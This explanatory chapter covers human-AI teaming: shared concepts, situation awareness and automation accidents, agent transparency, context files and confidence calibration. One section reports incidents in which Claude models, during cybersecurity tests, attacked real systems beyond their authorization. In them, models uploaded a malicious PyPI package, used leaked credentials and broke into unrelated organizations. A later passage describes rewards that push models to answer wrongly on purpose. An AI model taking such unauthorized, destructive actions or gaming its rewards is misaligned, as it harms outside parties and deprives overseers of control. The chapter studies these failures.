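Two people can agree on a name for a puzzle piece because both can see it once someone points it out. Grounding is harder when one partner doesn't have the concept.

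AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without studying human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that its internal representations still matched many human chess concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not have and tried to teach them to four of the world's top grandmasters.

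They found the concepts in several steps:

1. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that went with a particular plan of play.
2. They kept the patterns that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games.
3. They checked that another AI player, which did not know the concept, could learn it from examples.
4. They chose chess positions that showed the concept clearly and made them into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the answer.

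Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

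Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 after seeing AlphaZero's calculations, which is impressive for players with so little left to learn from other people. But the new puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group solved both sets without seeing the calculations. The grandmasters may also have learned to guess what AlphaZero tends to play without understanding each concept. Testing them on a concept they had not studied would have helped to separate these explanations.

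The grandmasters' comments suggest some real understanding. In one position, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop and then retreats it, which seems to waste a move. After studying the calculations, the grandmaster explained that the attack provokes a pawn move, and that White can later use that pawn to open the position. On another concept, however, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a first-round puzzle but missed its move in a later one.

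#### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples, and none of the concepts had a name. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and AI systems need new words for such concepts. Their premise is that the two divide up the world differently, so an existing word can hide the difference. When researchers call part of a network a "sentiment neuron", readers will assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind readers that they still have to find out what the neuron tracks.

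One method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. Training on pairs of better and worse responses changes only the numbers that represent this word. If nobody uses the word, the model behaves exactly as before.

A new word can convey a human concept to a model. Researchers asked a Gemma model to guess a number from 1 to 9, and it nearly always said 5 or 7. After 100 guesses, it had only about a 20% chance of having hit a randomly chosen number, whereas random guessing reaches 69% after 10. A new word for "diverse" made its guesses much more varied.

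A newly trained word can also convey a model's concept to people. The researchers trained another word on the responses that Gemma itself had scored highest and lowest, so that the word stood for what Gemma rates as a good response. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, the model wrote an enthusiastic one. When asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it didn't write the bad recipe most people would expect, but refused on the grounds that unsafe cooking could cause harm. The effect on the scores was modest, with an average of 3.8 out of 5 for the "good" responses and 3.2 for the others.

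Hewitt and colleagues argue for new words because long descriptions are hard to combine, whereas a short word can go into any sentence. They accept that people may be able to describe any concept at length in existing words, which is one objection to adding new ones. Another objection is that the gap will close by itself as models improve, but they expect it to widen because a system that outperforms people will have more concepts that people lack. The chess result gives some support to both sides, since AlphaZero seemed to have unfamiliar concepts but the grandmasters could discuss them afterwards in ordinary chess language.

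#### Does the same word mean the same concept?

A new word doesn't guarantee a shared concept either. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain new words they had learned. To check an explanation, they put it into a prompt in place of the word and saw whether the model behaved the same way. Some explanations passed even though they contained words that looked unrelated to the concept. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. An explanation can therefore produce the same behavior in the model as the new word while doing little to help a person understand the concept.

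Reused words may not show shared meaning either. In the basket experiment, pairs of GPT-5.2 copies reused at least 60% of their words from one round to the next, but they matched the baskets less accurately as the rounds went on. Poelitz and colleagues point out that a model can repeat a partner's phrase out of linguistic habit, without a shared plan or goal.

Partners don't need identical concepts to work together, since the grounding criterion requires only enough understanding for the task. But they do need to find out where their concepts differ, which means using a word in cases where the two readings lead to different results. A request for a bad tiramisu recipe immediately exposed a difference between a person's concept and Gemma's that a request for a good one would not have revealed.

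## How is a shared picture kept up while the situation changes?

A developer and a coding agent may agree on what pagination means but have different pictures of the situation an hour later, because a colleague has changed the database or a build has failed. Partners therefore have to keep updating their awareness. They may have seconds to do so in a cockpit. An agent that works alone for a day has more time, but its human partner may not be watching.

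### Watching instead of doing

When a system steers the ship or plans the route, the person is left to monitor it. People who only monitor tend to lose track of the situation and take over badly when the system fails. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people choose routes in a navigation task with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. The system then failed. Where situation awareness was low, people took longer to decide after the failure. Those who had worked with full automation still perceived the relevant facts (level 1) but understood them less well (level 2). People who kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness.

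Boredom and complacency could explain some of this, but Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone watching a program choose a route can see a traffic jam on the map without working out what it means for the route, which they would have to do if they were choosing it themselves.

Which part of the job people keep also matters. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment with 30 people in which performance was best when the computer carried out the actions, while nothing went wrong. After a failure, people who had not been carrying out the actions recovered worse. But awareness was higher when the computer chose among the options, so handing over decisions does not always make people less aware.

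Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results carry over to real workplaces. In a reply to the researcher David Kaber, they drew on twenty years of realistic simulator studies and wrote that human-factors models had been of little use in predicting performance in complex process control. Experienced plant operators may have ways of staying involved that a student in a two-hour experiment has not developed.

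### Seventeen miles off course

Mode confusion occurs when a person believes that a system is in one mode while it is in another. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how mode confusion caused a cruise ship to run aground in 1995 on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board.

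The ship's autopilot followed a programmed track using positions from a GPS satellite receiver. The NTSB (1997) explained in its safety recommendations that the antenna cable came loose about 52 minutes after departure and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading but does not account for sideways drift from wind and current. The receiver chirped for one second, displayed the letters SOL and DR on a screen three inches high, and marked its data as invalid. Nobody had connected an external alarm or programmed the autopilot to detect the change, so it kept steering by the estimates as if they were satellite positions.

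For more than 30 hours, none of the officers noticed the letters, although their testimony indicated that they knew what the letters meant. They plotted the ship's position every hour from the same receiver. Several warning signs appeared on the last evening:

- At about 18:45, the chief officer saw an object on radar roughly where he expected the buoy that marks the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare kept him from identifying it by eye, but he told the captain that the ship had passed the buoy.
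- From about 20:30, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. Nantucket has radio towers with red lights, which ships in the traffic lanes are usually too far away to see. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing.
- The second officer told the captain that he had seen the next buoy. He had not. He later testified that the GPS had shown the ship on track and that perhaps the radar had missed the buoy.
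- Shortly after 22:10, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the second officer again took no action.

At 22:25 the ship ran onto a shoal, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs, along with poor training and design.

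If the officers had been asked SAGAT questions about the ship's position, they would probably have agreed almost perfectly. But the chart, the map on the radar screen and the officers' confidence about the buoys all depended on one receiver, so their agreement added almost no evidence that the position was right. The bridge also had a Loran-C receiver, which uses radio stations on land and showed the correct position when the captain had it checked after the grounding. He had not looked at it earlier because his officers had reported the buoys and the map showed the ship on track.

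Unlike the officers of the *Royal Majesty*, who failed to notice a mode they understood, the pilot of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013, misunderstood the modes. He moved the thrust levers to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode where it no longer controlled airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. The aircraft became too slow and struck a seawall, killing three passengers. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) attributes the pilot's action to a "faulty mental model" of the automation. A more prominent warning might have been enough on the ship, but the pilot also needed better training or a simpler system.

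### What an agent should show

*Supporting Human-AI Teams* (Endsley, 2023) divides what a person must track into awareness of the task, the agent and the teamwork. On the *Royal Majesty*, the officers didn't know what mode the receiver was in (the agent), so they were wrong about the ship's position (the task). The captain also relied on his officers to confirm the buoys, not knowing that none of them had (the teamwork).

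One way to support awareness of the agent is to make the agent more transparent. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues, who worked for the US Army, proposed a model of agent transparency based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. An agent should show:

1. what it is doing and what it is trying to achieve;
2. why it is doing it;
3. what it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is.

For the ship's receiver, level 1 information would be that it was estimating the position from speed and heading, and level 2 that it had lost the satellites. The letters DR and SOL more or less conveyed both to anyone who noticed them. Level 3 would be that the position could be several miles off and getting worse, which the receiver did not show.

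Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the model with people who used an agent's recommendations to manage several unmanned vehicles. Everyone saw level 1 information, and the researchers then added the agent's reasons and its uncertainty. The National Academies' chapter on transparency gives these gains:

| Information added | Correct use of the agent's advice | Correct rejection of its advice |
|---|---|---|
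| Reasons | +11% | +12% |
| Uncertainty, on top of reasons | +2% | +14% |

Showing the agent's reasons helped people both use good advice and reject bad advice. Showing its uncertainty helped almost entirely with rejecting bad advice, so how much it helps depends on how often the agent is wrong. If the figures are percentage points and hold for other agents, showing uncertainty would improve about 3 decisions in 100 with an agent that is right 90% of the time (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 14), and about 7 in 100 with one that is right 60% of the time.

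More information could also overload people. Most of the studies that the committee cites, including one by Mercado and colleagues, found no increase in perceived workload, but at least one did. Wickens and colleagues reviewed 15 studies and found that transparency reduced the harm from being out of the loop. But the committee noted that studies differ so much in what they display that it is hard to tell which information helps.

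The best time to give people information about a system is also in dispute. The committee distinguishes display transparency, which shows what a system is doing now, from explainability, which gives the reasoning behind what it has already done or recommended. When time is short, the committee expects explanations to help mainly with later decisions, because people can't absorb them in the middle of an emergency. Others doubt that people under such pressure can even pay attention to a live display, and would explain the system in training and debriefings.

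### The AI pilot that waited for questions

A display only helps a person who looks at it. Human teammates also volunteer information when they think someone needs it. In the 2010s, Demir, McNeese, Cooke and colleagues studied teams in which an AI teammate rarely did this.

In their simulated drone crew, a navigator planned the route and knew the restrictions at each target, a pilot flew the drone, and a photographer took the pictures. The three communicated by text message. Before each photograph, the pilot had to get the restrictions from the navigator and agree on a speed and altitude with the photographer. The drone could move on once the photographer reported a good picture. Each of them could send such information without being asked (pushing it) or request it (pulling it).

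McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, compared ten crews with an AI pilot, ten with an inexperienced human pilot and ten with an experimenter acting as an experienced pilot. Over whole missions, the crews with the AI pilot did as well as those with an inexperienced human, but they processed individual targets less efficiently. The crews with the experimenter did best.

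Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2017) found in *Team situation awareness within the context of human-autonomy teaming* that drone crews that volunteered ("pushed") more information had better team situation awareness and performed better. Crews with an AI pilot volunteered less information than all-human crews. They also asked for ("pulled") less, so questions did not make up for what nobody volunteered. If the pilot doesn't mention that the drone is approaching a target too fast, the photographer may discover the problem only when the picture fails.

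However, the researchers did not vary pushing by itself. The AI pilot was also worse than a person at understanding messages, which could have slowed the crews down and discouraged conversation. The AI pilot predates large language models, which would have far less trouble with the crew's messages. But grounding research suggests that fluent models can still lack the separate skill of knowing what a partner will need to hear, and when.

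### When files outlast their meaning

People and agents who work together for days usually write down much of their shared picture, storing goals, plans and specifications in files that both can read. Lindley and colleagues argue that this creates a new problem, because a file can stay the same while its meaning for the work changes.

Suppose a specification calls for pagination on the trending memes page. The developer then tries infinite scroll, likes it and tells the agent to keep it, but nobody updates the specification. A week later, a new agent session reads the specification and replaces the infinite scroll with numbered pages. The agent correctly followed a specification that had gone out of date.

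What the new agent lacked was the status of the file. Lindley and colleagues suggest asking whether a goal or plan is still current, whether later work has superseded it and whether everyone on the team accepts it. The answers can differ from one member to another. They describe how teams maintain a workable basis for acting together as a cycle:

1. Build: the partners settle enough about goals, roles and dependencies to start work.
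2. Act: they do some of the work, which changes the situation.
3. Drift: their interpretations move apart. This can be harmless or even useful, but it causes trouble once it leads them to incompatible actions.
4. Rebuild: they compare interpretations and agree on enough to take the next step.

Rebuilding a shared picture takes time, so teams can't do it after every change. Lindley and colleagues propose prompting it at "consequential moments", when an action depends on something whose status is uncertain and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. Handing work to someone else is a typical case.

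The account draws on three qualitative cases. In the scientific team that used question loops, much of the discussion around the agent sessions never reached the shared files, so handoffs passed on results without the reasons behind them. In a machine-learning research team, seven participants said they had worked towards what they thought was the same objective but with different ideas of its priorities, and often discovered the mismatch only at the next meeting. Agents made this worse by producing more than any one person could follow.

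The third case was the researchers' own working environment. Agents there consulted the written goals first, although the team's thinking had often changed in later meetings. The agents also had access to transcripts of those meetings, but there were 186 transcripts, and it was hard to tell which ideas an agent was working from.

These cases make the problem easy to recognize, but the framework drew on them, so they cannot also test it. Lindley and colleagues say that nobody has yet applied it to new work. It would also be hard to prove wrong, because almost any disagreement can count as drift, and people may only discover afterwards whether it was harmful. Researchers could remind some teams to recheck their plans before actions that are hard to reverse, and give other teams the same number of reminders at random times. If both groups made the same number of serious mistakes, there would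 be little reason to focus on consequential moments.

#### Do context files help?

Many software projects now include a context file, often named AGENTS.md, that describes the project and its rules. Coding agents load it when they start work, so it can give every new session the same picture. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help.

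Four coding agents each tried 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from lesser-known projects whose developers had written context files. Each agent tried every task without a context file and with one written by an AI system. It also tried the 138 tasks with the developers' own files.

| Context file | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written, popular projects | −0.5% | +20% |
| AI-written, lesser-known projects | −2% | +23% |
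| Developer-written, lesser-known projects | +2.4% | up to +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the AI-written ones. Costs rose partly because the agents followed the files' instructions, running more tests and reading more of the code. They used the tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. However, descriptions of how the project was organized did not help them find the relevant code sooner.

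The evaluation may have given context files little chance to help. An AI system had rewritten the 138 task descriptions to specify the expected behaviour in detail, so the agents already had much of the information that a vague request would have left out. The evaluation also measured only whether the code passed its tests, so it could miss the benefit of a file that tells an agent how the team likes its code written.

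A smaller study, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), points the same way. It ran Anthropic's Claude Code on 15 tasks and OpenAI's Codex on 17, three times in each condition. Claude Code succeeded 53% of the time without context and 56% with the full file, while Codex went from 59% to 57%. With so few tasks, the study had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference. Khatri also found that most near misses came from design or implementation mistakes that no fact in the file would have prevented.

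The file did seem to save time in one project, where it included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per attempt, down from 3.7 without it, and finished about 23% sooner. This result comes from only five tasks, and Codex showed no such gain, but it makes sense that a file would help most with something an agent could otherwise learn only by wasting time.

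Neither study tested what happens when a context file goes out of date, the problem Lindley and colleagues describe. The finding that agents follow these files closely is concerning, because they will probably follow obsolete instructions too.

### Told that the internet was a simulation

An agent's instructions can also be wrong from the start. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test gave a model a fictional scenario and a secret to retrieve from a target machine. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

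At first, the testers and the models had the same false picture. The models later received evidence against it, during runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours in which nobody messaged them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

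Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the model had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. When security scanners installed its package, the model assumed they were scripted parts of the exercise, much as the second officer assumed the radar had missed a buoy.

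The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the copies had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. But Anthropic also paused the record of the incident at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after the model committed to the upload, it acknowledged that it might be in up to 88% of answers. By action 250 of about 1,880, this had dropped to around 15%. It fell to almost zero after a compaction, in which software replaces a long working record with a summary, and rose to about 40% after a second one. An agent's picture of its situation may therefore depend considerably on what a summary keeps or leaves out.

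#### Would a better picture have been enough?

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) gave an initial account of three of the incidents. At the time, the company thought the models had attacked real targets because they mistook them for simulated ones. Its later experiments suggested that this explanation was incomplete.

In one of them, Anthropic replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload and added signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real more often, with the share of replays rising from about 11% to 88%, but it went on acting outside the test environment about 45% of the time with or without the added signs. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and in 22% of those replays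 it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless as well as biased in how it read the evidence.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, because it assumed that a company with the same name as the fictional target must be part of the exercise. Nobody had authorized it to attack that company, so in Endsley's terms it was wrong about the teamwork, though right about the nature of the target. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead much less often.

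Reminders helped more when they were recent. A message restating which systems were in scope made Mythos 5 stop in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The agents in the context-file experiments followed their instructions well, but most averaged fewer than 60 steps per task. In a run of nearly 2,000 actions, an instruction given at the start may need repeating before any step that is hard to undo.

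In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were still willing to do so roughly 30% of the time.

The models also had no approved way to report that something was wrong with the test. In one incident, an internal research model's target machine shut down after 24 hours, and the model went looking for it on the real internet and broke into the systems of unrelated organizations. Anthropic replayed the run with one addition to the instructions, a command for ending the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model used the command within four turns of the target disappearing.

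## How well can AI systems judge their own uncertainty?

An agent can stop a failing task or hand it back to a person only if it can tell that the task is failing. Researchers test this ability in AI systems by comparing a confidence score for each answer or task with the result.

### Scoring confidence

Suppose a coding agent answers ten questions about a project, states 90% confidence in each answer, and gets seven right. Its calibration error is the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, here 20 percentage points.

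When confidence varies, researchers sort the answers into bins with similar confidence and take the gap in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average of those gaps:

ECE = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

The root-mean-square (RMS) version squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, so large gaps count more. If half the answers have no gap and the other half have a 40-point gap, the ECE is 20 points and the RMS error is about 28.

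The Brier score looks at each answer separately:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

A lower score is better. The agent's seven right answers each add (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and its three wrong ones each add 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 2.5, which divided by the ten answers gives a score of 0.25. If the agent had stated 70% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.21.

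A constant 70% is perfectly calibrated here, but it doesn't help the developer decide which answers to check. That depends on discrimination, which researchers usually measure as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and the same confidence for every answer gives 0.5, which is no better than chance.

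| Confidence on the ten answers | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 20 points | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 70% on all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 100% on five (all right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

In the last case, the developer can find all three mistakes by checking only five answers.

Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor discrimination. A developer who knows that an agent is always 20 points too confident can subtract 20 from its scores, but no such correction will separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same confidence.

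### Four ways to get a confidence figure

A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Using these probabilities as a measure of confidence takes almost no extra computation, although some providers don't reveal them. But they measure how likely the wording is, which can differ from how likely the claim is to be true. A model may split its probability among several ways of phrasing the same correct answer. It may also reach a wrong answer through reasoning, then assign a probability close to 100% to the words that state it. In the puzzle games, GPT-4.1's token probabilities greatly overstated how likely its answers were to be correct.

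Another way is to ask the model how confident it is. This takes only a few extra words and works for a whole task as well as a single answer. However, the reply is itself generated text and may not match whatever guides the model's behaviour. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that models' stated confidence strongly predicted which tasks they chose to attempt, which offers some reassurance on this point.

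Researchers can also ask a model the same question several times and see how often its answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong, and the disagreement shows that it was guessing. But repeated sampling doesn't reveal the right answer when a model keeps getting it wrong. Asked ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which has one, DeepSeek-V3 always answered 2 or 3. Ten samples also cost about ten times as much as one, which is a lot if each sample is an hour of an agent's work.

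The last method uses a probe, a small program trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer will be right. Some probes need only the question to make this prediction. Probes take little computation to run, but building one requires access to the model's internals and a set of answers that someone has already marked. A probe may also fail on kinds of questions its training did not cover.

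Wizwand's *Confidence Calibration on HLE (test)*, a table of published results, compares several methods on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge:

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Token probabilities, last step | 0.686 | 0.604 |
| The same, rescaled to be less extreme | 0.436 | 0.628 |
| HTC, a newer calibration method | 0.031 | 0.644 |

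HTC's error was about 95% lower than that of stated confidence, but its AUROC was only slightly higher. Its figures were much closer to the truth on average but still of little use for choosing which answers to check.

### Why do models guess?

Language models can judge their own uncertainty to some extent. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic showed that models could predict which questions they would answer correctly.

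Kalai and colleagues trace overconfidence to what happens after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities. If a model's probabilities for its more likely outputs were consistently too high, scaling them down would improve its predictions, so pretraining should remove the error. On multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers.

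A calibrated model still makes mistakes, especially about facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong after pretraining. Later training could teach it to avoid these errors by answering "I don't know".

They argue that models learn to guess instead of admitting uncertainty because the usual tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing is always the better policy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers who select and train models to do well on such tests will tend to get models that guess.

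Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and to mark it accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, or *p* − *pt* > *t* − *pt*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. The payoffs in the assembly-line game with Marvin set a threshold of 80% in the same way.

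Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Under ordinary marking, guessing raises its expected score from 60 to 70. With a threshold of 75%, guessing lowers it from 60 to −20, because the expected 30 wrong answers lose 3 points each.

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt this scoring. Adding a separate test for false answers would help less, because a model that expressed uncertainty would still score worse on all the other benchmarks.

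The argument explains well why models answer when they should decline, but less well why they attach high confidence to their guesses. A test that ignores stated confidence would not penalize a model for reporting only 20% confidence in a guess. Human preferences may be part of the reason. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones, and that models learn to produce such answers.

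The remedy also depends on the model estimating *p* well. A model that assigns 95% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time would still answer when the threshold is 90%, and would lose an average of 3 points per question.

### Training for better estimates

Researchers can train a model to give better estimates by including its stated confidence in the reward. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with a method called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual point for a right answer:

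Reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²

| | Confidence 100% | Confidence 70% | Confidence 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −1 | −0.49 | 0 |

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the model's expected reward is highest when it states *p* as its confidence. The expected Brier penalty is then *p*(1 − *p*), which leaves an expected reward of *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model also gets a higher expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

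Other penalties can teach a model to give wrong answers deliberately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the problem with a logarithmic penalty, which also favours accurate confidence but has no upper limit. Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model gives that answer with 30% confidence, its expected reward under a logarithmic penalty is about −0.31. It could get 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Under RLCR, the best answer has an expected reward of 0.09, so it is the better choice. Doubling the Brier penalty would reduce that reward to −0.12, making the deliberately wrong answer the better choice again.

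This problem also occurs in practice. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that badly designed rewards led models to sacrifice accuracy for better confidence scores, mostly on harder questions. Models should gain most from this trade on hard questions, since they have little chance of answering them correctly anyway. Some rewards that avoided the problem still produced overconfident models, and others produced underconfident ones.

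Damani and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while RLCR improved it. A later variant, *RL-ARC* (2026), trains on a model's confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

*Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to a small model that works with a larger one. RLCR rewards high confidence even when the right answer was a lucky guess. This method instead has the small model answer each question several times and compares its stated confidence with the share of those answers that were right. If three of eight answers are right, the target confidence for all eight is 37.5%. A small model that can estimate when it is likely to be wrong can leave those questions to the larger model, and presumably could leave them to a person.

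### How do the newest models score?

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions, mostly at graduate level or beyond. Models give an answer and a confidence figure for each question. When the benchmark was first published, models got under 10% right, with calibration errors above 80 points. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, April 2025) reported significantly lower calibration errors for those two models than for their predecessors. By August 2025, the most accurate model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard got 25% right, with a calibration error of 50 points.

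The table gives some late-2026 scores from Scale Labs' current *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, with model names from Wikipedia's article on the exam.

| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| First on the leaderboard | 54.8% | 39 |
| Second on the leaderboard | 46.5% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 |

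Much of this improvement could have come from higher accuracy alone, without better self-assessment. A model that gave every answer 94% confidence would have a calibration error of 86 points if it got 8% right, but only 39 points if it got 54.8% right, as the first-place model did.

The second model's result is stronger evidence of good self-assessment. The RMS error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so this model's error of 20 means its average confidence was at most about 67%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was equally accurate, but its error was as large as if it had reported 97% confidence in every answer.

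The exam probably makes models look more overconfident than they are on ordinary questions. Its makers accepted a question only if leading models of the time had failed it. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets a tenth of its 90%-confidence answers wrong, and it would look severely overconfident on a test made up only of those questions. This affects newer models less, because the makers didn't use them to select the questions. The answer key also has faults. In 2025, the research organization FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. When the key is wrong, a model that is confident in the correct answer gets marked as overconfident.

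*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tests and found that models, like people, were overconfident on average. But they were most overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. This can happen when a model's confidence varies less than its accuracy. For example, a model that is always 80% confident will be 30 points too high on a test where it gets half the answers right and 15 points too low on one where it gets 95% right. A developer therefore can't correct an agent's confidence on every job by subtracting its calibration error from one test.

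#### A test that penalizes wrong answers

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, comes close to what Kalai and colleagues recommend. Its index runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores zero when it gives as many wrong answers as right ones. Declining to answer carries no penalty. A wrong answer therefore subtracts as much as a right one adds, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%.

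OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 44 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, so its score implies that it answered roughly 24% of the questions incorrectly and declined only about 9%. When it did not answer correctly, it was more than twice as likely to give a wrong answer as to decline. GPT-6 Astra answered fewer questions correctly but scored higher because it gave fewer wrong answers.

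These scores come from the first version of the test. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so results from the two versions aren't comparable.

The index rewards knowledge as well as self-assessment, since a model can raise its score by learning more facts. The hallucination rate can mislead in the other direction, since a model can achieve a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question, which would make it a safe partner but not a very useful one. The very small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on the first version, at 1%.

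### Can an agent tell whether it will succeed?

An AI system answering a question has to judge its confidence in only one answer, but a coding job may involve dozens of steps, any of which can go wrong. Robotics researchers were working on how to judge confidence in whole tasks before language models could do such jobs. Brett Israelsen, Nisar Ahmed and colleagues divided a robot's confidence in itself into several parts: whether it has understood what the user wants, whether its model of the world fits the situation, whether its planning method is good enough, how the plan is likely to turn out, and how similar tasks went before. The robot can estimate how a plan will turn out by simulating it many times and looking at the spread of results.

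In 2019, the US defence research agency DARPA began its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme, which aimed to build systems that could assess their own ability at a task and explain it to a human partner. It is useful to distinguish an agent's reasons for doubt because they call for different responses. If the agent is unsure what a developer means by "pagination", a short reply from the developer can settle it, but if the agent is bad at database work, the developer may need to do that part.

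#### Before the work

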